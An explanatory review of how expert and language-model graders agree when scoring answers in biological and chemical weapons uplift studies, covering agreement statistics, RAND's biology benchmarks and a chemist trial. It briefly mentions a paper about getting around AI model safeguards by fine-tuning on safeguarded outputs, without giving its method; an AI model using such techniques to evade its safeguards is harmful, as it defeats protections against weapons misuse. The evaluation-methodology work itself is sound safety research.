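# Agreement between expert and LLM graders in biological and chemical uplift studies

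## How uplift answers are graded and how agreement is measured

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI model improves performance on a task over a stated baseline, usually internet search. Uplift can be studied for any task, but the studies covered here concern biological and chemical weapons. Governments and AI developers want to know whether a model could help an untrained person complete work that normally takes years to learn, and developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Participants aren't allowed to make an actual weapon, so in most of these studies they produce written work, such as an answer to a laboratory question, a protocol or a plan. A grader then scores this work, and any grading errors affect the measured uplift. The grader may be an expert grader, meaning a person with training in the relevant biology or chemistry, or a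 model grader, meaning a language model that scores answers (also called an autograder or LLM judge).

The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how four organisations use it. RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ties the word to bad actors and harmful tasks. Anthropic ties it to weapons risks without giving a method. OpenAI, when it uses the word at all, has meant the improvement of one model version over another. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) define uplift as a model's effect on human performance relative to the tools people already have. This is close to RAND's definition but specifies a baseline.

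OpenAI's usage reflects a difference in method. In a trial with human participants, researchers typically assign people at random to work with or without the model, and the uplift is the difference between the two groups' scores. In a model-only benchmark, the model answers a fixed set of questions, and its developer compares the score with that of human experts or with a threshold. A benchmark avoids the cost of recruiting participants, but it doesn't test how people interact with the model. Several researchers who had worked on uplift trials told McCaslin and colleagues that participants often use the AI less than expected, so a model may be able to give an answer that its user never gets from it.

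For this reason, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written benchmarks with those from laboratory work. Laboratory trials are rare. One pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), recruited people who had never worked in a biology laboratory, and it was too small to yield statistically significant results. Still, researchers can see whether a laboratory experiment worked, while for a written plan they have to rely on the grader's opinion.

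### From one answer to a headline figure

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Amazon ran on a pre-release model. The 527 participants, who had little relevant training, each received a scenario for a fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack and wrote a plan in stages, using either a search engine or the model. Two technical experts and two operational experts (people who know how violent groups and security forces work) then read each plan separately, without knowing whether a model had helped. The technical experts scored each stage for accuracy and completeness on an 11-point scale and estimated, as a percentage, how likely it was to succeed. If two experts' scores differed by three or more points, or their estimates by 30 or more percentage points, an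 adjudicator joined them. Each plan's score was the average of its ratings, each group's score was the average over its plans, and the main result was the difference between the groups' scores.

Amazon's researchers called a difference material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least 10% of the scale, and held both for plans written with the model from scratch and for older plans revised with it. The difference for radiological plans met that test, but the differences for chemical and biological plans did not. On an 11-point scale, 10% is one point. Two experts can differ by two points on the same stage, twice the smallest difference that counts as material, without anyone intervening. Random disagreement of that size mostly averages out over groups of forty-odd plans. A bias that all the graders share does not, and it does the most damage if it favours AI-assisted text.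 *Principles and Guidelines* lists superficial fluency and verbosity among the things that can raise a score without any gain in skill. Differential grading error, which is error that is larger or smaller for AI-assisted answers than for baseline answers, can create or conceal uplift.

Treating these expert scores as truth has a further problem. Nobody carried out the plans, so an expert's estimate of success is a projection, as Gupta and colleagues concede. A model grader that matched the experts perfectly would be matching their projections, which could differ from what would happen if someone carried out the plans.

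A model-only test is graded in the same way but involves fewer people. *FrontierScience* (2026), a science benchmark, includes open-ended research questions, each with a rubric, which is a written list of pass/fail criteria worth 10 points in total. A model grader (GPT-5) reads the answer and awards the points, and a score of seven or more counts as a success. One point can change the verdict only when an answer is near that threshold. Because the points are added together, an answer can also pass despite a critical error, a mistake that would make the whole procedure fail however good the rest is. For example, an answer that loses only one point for such a mistake scores nine and passes.

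### Why models grade, and what they grade with

Expert time is the main bottleneck in grading. The Amazon trial used 67 experts. About a third of the participants wrote two versions of their plan, so at four to six ratings per plan, the trial must have needed at least about 2,800 ratings. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI systems could give preliminary scores for experts to check, provided the method is first calibrated against fully human grading. This could save a lot of money. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) put the cost of their best model grader at less than a thousandth of the cost of even nonexpert human graders. A model also finishes in minutes or hours, which matters to a developer with a release date.

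Secrecy also limits who can grade. Dev and colleagues withhold two biology question sets because the contents are sensitive, and each additional human grader is another person who reads such material. McCaslin and colleagues discuss how security clearances and legal constraints limit who can take part in a study. They do not extend this to graders, but the same limits probably apply, since a grader sees both the questions and the best answers.

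Experts are still the usual standard for grading. The aim is to find out whether a procedure would work, and people who have done similar work are the closest thing to an authority on that. Dev and colleagues call human graders the current gold standard, but warn in the same passage that these graders make mistakes.

Expert and model graders usually work from a rubric, and rubrics differ a good deal in how much understanding they require. A keyword rubric gives points when listed technical terms or values appear, so it requires almost no understanding and gives points for the right words even in a procedure that could never work. The Amazon trial used a similar method to detect technical instruction, counting any conversation that contained a word from a list of instructional terms and a word from a list of scientific ones. By that test, 96% of the model-assisted biological cases contained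 technical instruction, while experts placed only 19% at expert level or above. The gap is not an error rate, because the two figures measure different things, but a test that nearly every case passes cannot separate good instruction from bad.

More demanding rubrics list what a correct answer must contain. A model grader can check the whole list at once, or check each item separately and add up the results; Dev and colleagues tried both. In an anchored comparison, the model grader instead compares the answer with a fixed reference answer, subgoal by subgoal. Some designers give graders example answers that have already been marked. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark built on written cases, graders had two or three examples for each mark from 0 to 3.

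All of these methods give the grader a judgment that someone else has already made. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six model configurations grade the same answers to twelve school exam questions with the full rubric, with only the official answer, and with neither. Lin measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between graders. The ICC was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. With neither, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by about 7% of full marks. The graders could still manage a mathematics question that they could solve themselves, but where only the answer key could determine what was correct, the gap between scores for good and bad answers shrank to about a third of its former size.

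Lin writes that without the rubric "grading turns back into answering". This is awkward for uplift studies because a model that grades a protocol unaided must be able to judge whether the protocol would work, which is close to the capability the study is meant to test. A grader from the same model family as the tested model may also make the same mistakes. However, Lin's evidence comes from school examinations, and no human marked the answers, so it concerns how far models agree with one another. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) reports that a structured rubric brought all four models closer to the human grades on every measure. None of the models fully reproduced the spread of the human grades, and the mismatch was greatest near the top of the scale.

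A rubric covers only the mistakes its author foresaw. An expert reading a protocol can notice an unlisted step that would make the protocol fail, but a grader that only applies the rubric has no way to record it.

### Four measures and what they leave out

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It is easy to understand and easy to inflate, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

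$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the agreement rate expected if each grader kept its own overall pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Suppose an expert grades 20 answers and fails 2 of them for a critical error, and a model grader passes all 20. They agree on 18 answers, so $p_o$ is 0.9. The expert passes 90% and the model 100%, so by chance they would both pass $0.9 \times 1.0 = 0.9$ of the answers and never both fail one. That makes $p_e$ 0.9 as well, and kappa is zero. The model grader agrees with the expert on 90% of the answers but misses both critical errors, and a grader that passed every answer without reading it would get the same result.

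Kappa has a limitation too. The table adds three invented graders who also agree with the expert on 18 of 20 answers.

| Expert fails | Model fails | Both fail | Agreement rate | Kappa | Critical errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 90% | 0.44 | 1 of 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 90% | 0.62 | 2 of 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 90% | 0.62 | 2 of 4 |

The last two rows have the same kappa, but in one the model is too strict and catches every critical error, while in the other it misses half of them. Kappa treats the two graders as interchangeable, so it does not distinguish false alarms from misses, which have very different consequences in this field. Studies can show the difference only by publishing the count in the right-hand column.

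Many rubrics produce a score rather than a verdict, and researchers often measure agreement between scores with rank correlation, most commonly Spearman's. It compares how two graders order the answers, with 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse. Suppose an expert scores five answers 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10, and a model grader scores each one two points too high, at 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The rank correlation is 1, even though every model score is wrong. With a pass mark of seven, as in *FrontierScience*, the expert passes one answer and the model passes three. Rank correlation may be enough for a developer who only wants to know which of two models is better, but not for checking a safety threshold, which depends on the scores themselves.

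Correlations and related measures such as the ICC also depend on how varied the answers are. In the Lin study, one group of questions had an ICC of 0.466, against about 0.95 for two others, even though graders disagreed by similar amounts. The gap between the highest and lowest grader on an answer averaged about 8% of full marks in that group and about 9% elsewhere. The ICC was lower because the answers in that group received similar marks, which left little real difference between them to measure. An uplift study whose participants all write similarly weak protocols could therefore have a low ICC even with perfectly careful graders.

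Normalized mean absolute error deals with level directly. It is the average distance between two graders' scores, divided by the length of the scale:

$$\text{NMAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|m_i - e_i|}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

where $m_i$ and $e_i$ are the model's and the expert's scores for answer $i$. Dev and colleagues use it, with the expert score as the truth, because dividing by the length makes a 0–6 scale comparable with a 1–6 one. The grader who is always two points too high on a 0–10 scale gets 0.2, so the fault that rank correlation missed is now visible. Its direction is not: a grader who is always two points too low gets 0.2 as well.

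Averaging also hides rare, large errors. For example, a model grader might match the expert exactly on 18 of 20 answers but give 9 out of 10 to the other two, which the expert scored zero for a critical error. Its normalized error would be 0.09, slightly better than the 0.10 of a grader that is off by one harmless point on every answer. Root-mean-square error, which squares each distance before averaging, reverses the order (about 0.28 against 0.10). *Watson & Holmes* reports it together with the rate of exact agreement. This pair is better than most for critical errors, though it does not identify which answers were misgraded.

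### When the experts disagree

All four measures compare a model with an expert as if the expert's score were fixed, but a second expert would often have given a different score. McCaslin and colleagues attribute such disagreement to ambiguous instructions, borderline answers and personal bias, and sometimes to real uncertainty in the field. Some of this disagreement can be reduced. In *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality* (2026), a study of teaching questions, kappa between human raters rose from 0.73 to 0.78 after the researchers rewrote the rubric. The raters scored a different set of questions under each version, so the new rubric may not explain the whole increase.

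The remaining disagreement between experts limits how well any model grader can appear to perform. If two experts' scores correlate at $r$, and their errors are independent and of similar size, then a grader that knew the true score of every answer would correlate with either expert at only $\sqrt{r}$. If $r$ is 0.64, that limit is 0.8. Averaging the scores of three experts would raise it to about 0.92. This is a good reason to treat the mean of three biologists' grades as the truth, as Dev and colleagues did on one biology benchmark.

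A modest figure for model–expert agreement is therefore hard to interpret without the expert–expert figure. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the rank correlation between automated and human scores was 0.54, and only 40% of scores were within 10 percentage points of each other, but independent human graders agreed with one another only about as well. *Watson & Holmes* accepted its model grader on the same reasoning. This is a fair argument for replacing one human grader with a model, but it does not establish that either is right, because graders who agree can all be wrong. Lin guarded against this by including blank answer sheets and official answers, whose proper scores were known beforehand. An uplift study could similarly include protocols that contain a planted critical error.

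McCaslin and colleagues point out that a majority vote can suppress a legitimate dissent. Averaging the experts' scores can do the same. Suppose three experts give a protocol 9, 9 and 2, and the third scores it low because she alone has seen that one step would ruin it. The mean is 6.7. A model grader that misses the error and gives a 7 is then only 0.3 points from the mean, while the expert who caught the error is 4.7 points from it.

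## RAND: doctoral biologists and model graders on laboratory questions

Two reports from RAND, a policy research organisation in the United States, compare model graders with doctoral biologists on the same laboratory questions. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, gave 11 language models factual questions and asked them for step-by-step protocols for common laboratory techniques that a person could use to make a stand-in for a biological threat. A model grader scored the answers. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 did best, and models with better general reasoning scored higher.

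These rankings depend on the grader. Persaud and colleagues write that their model grader "reaches parity with human experts" when it applies their rubrics, but they call the evidence preliminary and ask for a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy. RAND's summary of the report gives no figure for this agreement. Two months later, McCaslin and colleagues proposed that developers should at least state whether they checked a model grader against experts, against another model grader or not at all, and give the level of agreement if they did check.

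*Watson & Holmes* supports its parity claim by reporting agreement both among its human markers and between them and its model grader. Five markers independently graded a set of sample answers and agreed with each other 88.6% of the time. GPT-4.1, using the best of five versions of the grading instructions, agreed with them 87.4% of the time. Its root-mean-square error was 0.41, compared with 0.40 between the markers. Replacing a person with the model therefore lowered agreement by about one percentage point. The true drop may be slightly larger, because the developers chose the best version using the same answers on which they measured its agreement.

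### What the rubrics ask of a grader

In the RAND set, doctoral biologists wrote a separate rubric of 1 to 22 items for each question. The grader scores each item 1 if it is present in the answer and 0 if it isn't. Judging whether an item is present is harder than matching keywords, because a model can phrase the same step in many ways, but much easier than deciding whether a protocol would work.

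Persaud and colleagues name the sequence of steps among the rubric design problems they still had to address. Unless the rubric has an item for order, a protocol could include every required step in an order that ruins the experiment and still get full marks.

Earlier evidence suggests that models grade best when checking whether something is present. In *From Intention To Implementation* (2024), three domain experts reviewed a model grader's verdicts and written reasons on 18 biomedical protocols, all generated by a GPT-4o system for one research objective. By majority vote, the experts accepted 91.1% of its judgments about completeness but only 71.3% of its judgments about correctness. The experts also agreed with one another most closely on correctness, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.95, so most of the model's mistakes there were probably clear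 rather than borderline. The sample is narrow, and reading the model's reasons may have made the experts readier to accept its verdicts. Even so, a model grader could do well on RAND's rubrics and still be poor at noticing that a step is wrong.

### Five model graders against three biologists

Dev and colleagues reused the 48 questions in April 2026 under the name BioTAQ (Biology Techniques and Questions). Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, had written one answer to each question, and three doctoral biologists had graded every answer. Dev and colleagues treated the average of the three biologists' scores as the correct score. Five models then graded the same answers in two ways. The single-rubric method put the whole rubric in one prompt, and the list-of-items method used a separate prompt for each rubric item. The table gives each grader's normalized mean absolute error.

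| Grader | Whole rubric at once | Item by item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| Nonexpert people | 0.187 | – |

On a ten-item rubric, GPT-4.1's error amounts to 1.2 points per answer and Claude 3.5 Haiku's to 2.6. The estimates are rough because they come from only 48 answers. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.1's error runs from 0.086 to 0.163, which includes the error estimates for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini.

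The two columns differ most in their spread. With the whole rubric in one prompt, the worst model had more than twice the error of the best. When the models graded item by item, all five had errors between 0.136 and 0.155. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved the most, and its two confidence intervals barely overlap, while the changes for the other four could easily be due to chance. The gap between models probably came from the difficulty of tracking many items at once. Dev and colleagues explain the smaller models' results the same way. If the gap had come mainly from differences in biology knowledge, it should have remained when the grading method changed.

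Whether 0.120 is a good result depends on how far a single biologist's score would be from the truth. Dev and colleagues don't report this, but it could be calculated by comparing each biologist's score with the average of the other two. Some of GPT-4.1's error must come from disagreement among the biologists. For example, if a question has a single rubric item and two of the three biologists award the point, the truth is 0.67. A grader can only give 0 or 1, so its error is at least 0.33.

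Dev and colleagues also don't compare the graders with one that gives every answer zero, a comparison that could make the results look worse. Such a grader's error would equal the average score of the answers. If Mistral-7B earned 15% of the available points on average, the error would be 0.15, lower than that of the nonexperts and three of the five models in the first column. The paper doesn't report Mistral-7B's average score, so it is hard to tell how much of the low error reflects grading skill and how much reflects answers that nearly everyone would mark down.

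### Nonexperts with the same rubric

For the human comparison, Dev and colleagues recruited three research assistants who had taken no biology beyond introductory college courses. The assistants received the biologists' rubrics but no training, and each graded all 48 answers in about four hours.

In the unadjusted comparison, GPT-4.1 had a lower average error than the nonexperts (0.134 over three scoring runs, against 0.187), and the gap of 5.3 percentage points was statistically significant. When Dev and colleagues added grader fixed effects, which allow each grader to have a different typical error, the gap shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer significant.

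The smaller figure, 1.5 points, is most likely GPT-4.1's lead over a single nonexpert. Because every grader is either a person or the model, a regression cannot estimate both a separate effect for each grader and an average effect of being a model. Statistical software usually handles this by treating one grader as the reference. The estimated nonexpert error also fell from 0.187 to 0.137, even though the nonexperts' scores were the same in both calculations, which suggests that 0.137 is one nonexpert's error. If so, the other two averaged about 0.21, and one person without a biology background would have come close to the model while two would have done much worse.

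Neither calculation shows that GPT-4.1 and the nonexperts are equally accurate, although the report's cost appendix describes their accuracy as equivalent. Dev and colleagues calculated that the study could reliably detect only a gap of 8 points or more. The 1.5-point estimate has a standard error of 2.1 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 5.6-point lead for the model to a 2.6-point lead for the nonexperts. That range is probably too narrow, because the 288 scores in the regression all concern the same 48 answers, and half of the scores come from repeated runs of one model at a setting meant to make its output repeatable.

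The rules on outside help are also unclear. According to one chapter of the report, the instructions discouraged outside resources such as web search, but according to an appendix, the team neither encouraged nor discouraged the use of the internet or AI tools. If any research assistants pasted answers into a chatbot, the human baseline partly reflects a model's grading too.

Still, an average error of 0.187 is fairly low for people with almost no training in the subject. It suggests that the rubric supplies much of the expertise needed for grading, and that a careful reader can apply it. Lin's results with school examinations also suggest this. RAND did not have nonexperts grade without the rubric, so it is unknown how much the rubric helped on BioTAQ.

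If the expertise is in the rubric, agreement with the biologists means less than it appears to. The biologists used the same lists, so they too had no obvious way to deduct points for a critical error that a list omitted. The expert score would then be too high, and a model grader that missed the error would match it. BioTAQ can show that a model applies a checklist much as a biologist does, but not whether the model would notice errors that take a biologist's expertise to catch.

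### Grading an agent's log

The second biology set, TwistDNA, is an internal RAND benchmark in which an AI agent tries to order DNA through a supplier's software interface. Seven models made ten attempts each. One of three doctoral biologists read the log of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 6 for how well the agent completed the task. Given the same rubric in a single prompt, GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.038 against these scores, less than a third of its error on BioTAQ.

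Across 70 attempts on a seven-level scale, 0.038 comes to 16 points in total, which could be distributed in different ways. GPT-4.1 might have been one point off on 16 attempts and exactly right on the other 54. It might also have given full marks to two complete failures and been one point off on four other attempts.

The figure is probably low in large part because the graders scored logs, which record what the agent did and how the supplier's system responded. A grader can often see from a log whether a step succeeded, but a written protocol has no such record. The expert standard is weaker here than on BioTAQ because only one biologist scored each attempt, so any mistake by that biologist counts as an error by the model grader.

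RAND's headline result is that the single-rubric method reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to weaker model graders, not to people. The 9-point reduction is GPT-4.1's improvement over GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA. The larger reductions come from HarmBench, a set of answers to harmful requests in areas such as cybercrime and harassment. The test did not include BioTAQ.

### Why longer instructions did not help

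Dev and colleagues also tried to improve the grading instructions automatically. In metaprompting, a model rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, stricter decision rules and examples. DSPy, a software framework for tuning prompts, tries many versions of the instructions and keeps those that produce the least error on a practice set. Neither method helped much with biology. On BioTAQ, GPT-4.1's error was 0.129 with metaprompting and 0.122 with DSPy, about the same as with the plain rubric. GPT-4o's error more than doubled with DSPy, from 0.131 to 0.283.

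The practice set is a likely reason. Expert-graded answers are scarce, so Dev and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write answers meant to deserve a particular score and had a second model, o4-mini, grade them. They kept an answer only if the two scores matched, and an expert then reviewed the remaining answers and corrected wrong scores. The answers removed by this filter probably include many of the hard cases, so the prompt was tuned on few of the answers that a grader is most likely to get wrong. Dev and colleagues suspect that the method overfitted to the synthetic answers and warn that the filtering may hide subtle failures.

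On TwistDNA, four of the five models had the same error with DSPy (0.188), and their statistical comparisons with GPT-4.1 nano were identical to four decimal places. Independent judgments would be very unlikely to match this closely, so the tuned instructions probably led all four models to give every attempt the same score. If so, 0.188 is roughly the error a grader can achieve on TwistDNA without reading the logs, and GPT-4.1's 0.038 is a real improvement. The same baseline would be useful for BioTAQ.

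Splitting the rubric into items didn't help on TwistDNA either, and GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.038 to 0.086. For the stronger models in this study, putting the experts' own rubric in a single prompt worked at least as well as any more elaborate method. This is convenient for sensitive tests because the biologists can check the exact instructions the model receives.

### What grading costs

Each nonexpert cost $240 to grade the 48 BioTAQ answers, at $60 an hour for four hours. GPT-4.1 graded them for about 16 cents in 16 seconds, so a nonexpert cost 1,500 times as much and took 900 times as long. At the pay recommended by Prolific, a crowd-work platform, which is about $16 an hour with fees, a person would still cost 400 times as much.

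These comparisons are with nonexperts, and Dev and colleagues give no cost for the doctoral biologists. They also acknowledge that their estimates assume expert grades already exist. A developer with a new set of questions has to pay for those grades before finding out whether the model grader is reliable, and saves money only afterwards. If 11 models each answered the 48 questions once, three biologists would have to make 1,584 gradings to cover all 528 answers. Checking the grader on 48 answers takes 144 gradings, and GPT-4.1 could then grade the full set for less than two dollars.

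At these prices, cost is little reason to choose one grader over another. Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, partly because they are slower and more expensive. But grading BioTAQ would cost only $16 even with a model a hundred times as expensive as GPT-4.1. Their better reason is that many reasoning models don't offer the setting that makes output repeatable, so the same answer might get a different score on a second run. A developer could deal with this by running the grader several times and reporting the spread of scores.

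Dev and colleagues advise evaluators to use model graders to replace or supplement nonexpert graders, and they encourage benchmark developers to check their model graders against domain experts before relying on them. They do not recommend replacing expert graders, although the word "parity" in the earlier report might lead a reader to expect that.

### Weak answers and older graders

These error figures don't show whether a grader scores too high or too low. Dev and colleagues chart each grader's average bias on each benchmark in an appendix, but draw no conclusions from it in the text. If GPT-4.1's error of 0.120 on BioTAQ came entirely from scoring too high, an answer that the biologists scored at 60% would typically get 72% and clear a pass mark of 70%.

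Mistral-7B wrote all 48 BioTAQ answers, so even a clear picture of that bias would apply only to text from one model. The dataset has no answers from people working with a search engine or with a model, so it cannot be used to measure differential grading error between those two groups.

The answers also come from a weak model, Mistral-7B, whose mistakes are likely to be plain omissions that a checklist of required items catches easily. A strong model is more likely to include every item but get a detail wrong. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, found that many tasks in such benchmarks no longer distinguish between current models, and that recent gains were mostly in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. Developers now need reliable grades for answers to those difficult tasks,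 and those answers probably look very little like Mistral-7B's.

Grader models have also improved. All five models in the RAND study were old when the report appeared, and none used extended reasoning. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a set of 149 tasks in which a model has to extend or modify a published laboratory protocol, uses a reasoning model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to grade each rubric item separately. The paper compared two grader models and found no significant difference between their scores, although this is agreement between models rather than with experts. A current reasoning model would probably beat 0.120 on the BioTAQ answers, but the RAND figures don't show how closely it would agree with three biologists grading a current model's protocols.

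## Chemists and two model graders on chemical-weapons answers

RAND's biologists and model graders worked from the same checklists, so their agreement could not show whether a model notices a mistake that the checklist leaves out. A trial with chemists in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. The chemists read pairs of answers to chemical-weapons questions and, without a rubric, said which answer would be more useful to a novice. The paper is mainly about a way around the safeguards on AI models. To choose a grader for measuring how well it worked, the researchers compared the chemists' judgments with those of two model graders, one using a keyword rubric and the other an anchored comparison.

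### What a keyword rubric rewards

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) devised the keyword rubric for *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper on filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues describe the method as almost entirely automated. A version of Claude 3.6 Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests writes many answers to a task, and a language model picks out the technical terms and values that recur in them. Terms that serve the same purpose form a group, and an answer earns one point for each group it includes a term from. The rubrics therefore list what a strong model tends to write, unlike RAND's, which list what doctoral biologists think a correct answer needs.

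Under this system, an answer can lose points only by leaving out a keyword, so wrong steps aren't penalized. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that high-scoring procedures could contain steps in a physically implausible order. They also report that the grader often gives credit for terms used in the wrong context. In one of their examples, an answer misdescribed the product and recommended an unsuitable way of purifying it. The answer lost no points for this critical error because no rubric item covered it.

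Even when a mistake replaces a keyword, the penalty is small. The rubrics that Kaunismaa and colleagues built themselves have about 15 groups each, so one wrong value lowers the score by about 7% of the total, whether the error slightly reduces the yield or destroys the product.

### How an anchored comparison works

Kaunismaa and colleagues designed the anchored comparison to catch such mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 write reference answers to the task, called anchors, and a model identifies three or four subgoals that the anchors have in common. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compares the tested answer with an anchor and lists technical points on which they differ. It weights each point by importance, so a ruinous mistake can count for more than a slightly imprecise value, and it scores both answers on every subgoal. The final score is the average difference, shifted so that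 it can't be negative:

$$S = 4 + \frac{1}{JK}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(t_{jk} - a_{jk}\right)$$

Here $t_{jk}$ and $a_{jk}$ are the scores of the tested answer and of anchor $j$ on subgoal $k$. Kaunismaa and colleagues describe the calculation only in words, but this formula fits their description. In the version of the grader the chemists saw, subgoal scores run from 1 to 5, so the differences run from −4 to 4 and the final score from 0 to 8. A score of 4 means the answer is as good as the anchors.

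Averaging limits how much a critical error can lower the final score. Suppose an answer matches the anchors on three of four subgoals but contains a mistake in the fourth that would ruin the whole procedure. The answer can lose at most four points on that subgoal, which lowers the final score by one point, to 3, only slightly below parity.

Kaunismaa and colleagues argue that an anchor has to be a consistent point of comparison but doesn't have to be correct. This is reasonable for ranking answers, though it means that a score of 4 has no fixed meaning, since an answer can reach it by matching a good anchor or a bad one.

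The grader has no answer key, so its judgments depend on how accurate the model is about chemistry, and Kaunismaa and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes invents claims. They average over several runs and several anchors to reduce the effect. To measure the grader's stability, they repeated the same comparisons and used a language model to check whether the runs made the same points. About 77% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's points agreed in some way with those of other runs. In a further experiment, the figure was 76% when it compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers with those of Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker open-weight model, and 60% when it compared two answers by Claude. The grader was therefore less stable when the answers were close in quality. Averaging helps with claims that change from run to run, but it doesn't correct chemistry errors that the grader repeats every time.

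### What the chemists preferred

The trial covered four of the paper's eight tasks, all of them about synthesis, with 30 pairs of answers for each. The answers came from Llama 3.3 70B, a retrained version of it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chemists supplied by Surge AI, a data-labelling company, rated each pair on an 8-point scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better, and explained their choice. They then read Gemini's comparison of the same two answers and rated that as well. This order kept the model's reasoning from influencing their preferences, a risk in *From Intention To Implementation*, where experts judged a model's verdicts and reasons together.

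The trial took about a week and cost $20,545.50, or about $171 per pair. RAND's nonexperts cost $5 per answer. The trial cost more partly because its chemists also wrote explanations and reviewed the model's comparison.

| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement rate with chemists | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored comparison, revised after the trial | 88% | 0.54 |
| Anchored comparison, as the chemists saw it | 87% | 0.55 |
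| Keyword rubric | 75% | 0.32 |
| Prefer the longer answer | 72% | 0.43 |

A grader that guessed between the two answers would agree with the chemists about half the time. If the order of the answers was random, the agreement rates correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.76 for the revised comparison, 0.50 for the rubric and 0.44 for the length rule.

The keyword rubric barely outperforms a rule based on answer length alone. Its three-point lead amounts to about four pairs out of 120, which could easily be chance. It does worse than length on rank correlation.

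These correlations look low given the agreement rates, since a grader that chose the same answer as the chemists in 88% of pairs would normally have a correlation well above 0.54 over the whole scale. Kaunismaa and colleagues present the correlations as a test of calibration, so they probably measure whether a grader's margin grows as the chemists' preference gets stronger. Calibration in this sense matters more for uplift than the agreement rate does, because uplift is calculated from the size of score differences. By this measure, the difference in length between two answers predicted the strength of the chemists' preference better than the difference in their keyword scores did.

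The mix of pairs also made high agreement easier to reach. In 76 of the 120 pairs, the two answers came from different models, and a grader could do well on those by recognising the stronger model's writing. If the chemists had always preferred the stronger model, such a grader would match them on all 76 pairs and, by guessing, on about half of the other 44, for 82% agreement overall. The anchored comparison did better than this, so it probably also told good answers from bad ones by the same model. The rubric could have reached its 75% without being able to do so. Agreement figures for each type of pair would show whether either grader had this ability, but Kaunismaa and colleagues don't report them.

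### What the 88% applies to

After the trial, Kaunismaa and colleagues revised the anchored comparison, mainly to make it cheaper. They cut the number of points per subgoal from ten to four, which shortened the written comparisons by about 55%, and simplified the instructions. They also added a reminder about unit conversions because the chemists had found mistakes in them. They then tested the revised grader against the same chemist ratings. Reusing data that helped to improve a grader can inflate the result, but agreement rose by only one point, so any inflation is probably small.

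A bigger problem is that the trial didn't use anchors. For both the original and the revised version, the grader compared the two answers in each pair directly. In the paper's main results, the grader compares each answer with anchors, so the difference between two models comes from two separate sets of comparisons. The trial is good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro can often identify which of two answers a chemist would prefer, but weaker evidence for the 0–8 scores.

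The chemists judged how useful an answer would be to a novice, but the instructions for the version of the grader they saw described a reader with years of laboratory experience. An answer that leaves out a basic step might be fine for an experienced chemist and useless to a novice, so some of the disagreement may reflect the instructions rather than mistakes by the grader.

The 88% figure is also hard to judge because Kaunismaa and colleagues don't report how often the chemists agreed with one another. They don't say how many chemists took part, or whether more than one read each pair. They describe the graders as chemical weapons experts in the main text but as chemistry experts in the appendix, where Surge AI's summary describes them as organic chemists. These are different kinds of expertise. In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask for graders' qualifications and any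 training they received, because people who don't know enough about the field may be unsuitable graders.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing dangerous capabilities across models, reports an intraclass correlation of 0.85 among three domain experts who scored how usable harmful chemical-biological answers were. The model grader's rank correlation with the experts was 0.63. Because the experts agreed so closely with each other, most of the model grader's disagreement with them probably comes from the model grader itself. The same calculation isn't possible for the chemists in the Surge AI trial.

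### The chemists' comments on the grader

The chemists rated 86 of the 120 written comparisons better than "okay" and five worse, though in one of those five cases the chemist had received no comparison to rate. Surge AI's representative reported that the grader impressed the chemists and had caught most of the errors they found. The chemists also noticed that the grader occasionally made numerical errors when it corrected an answer, and sometimes made overly charitable assumptions in favour of an answer it had already judged better.

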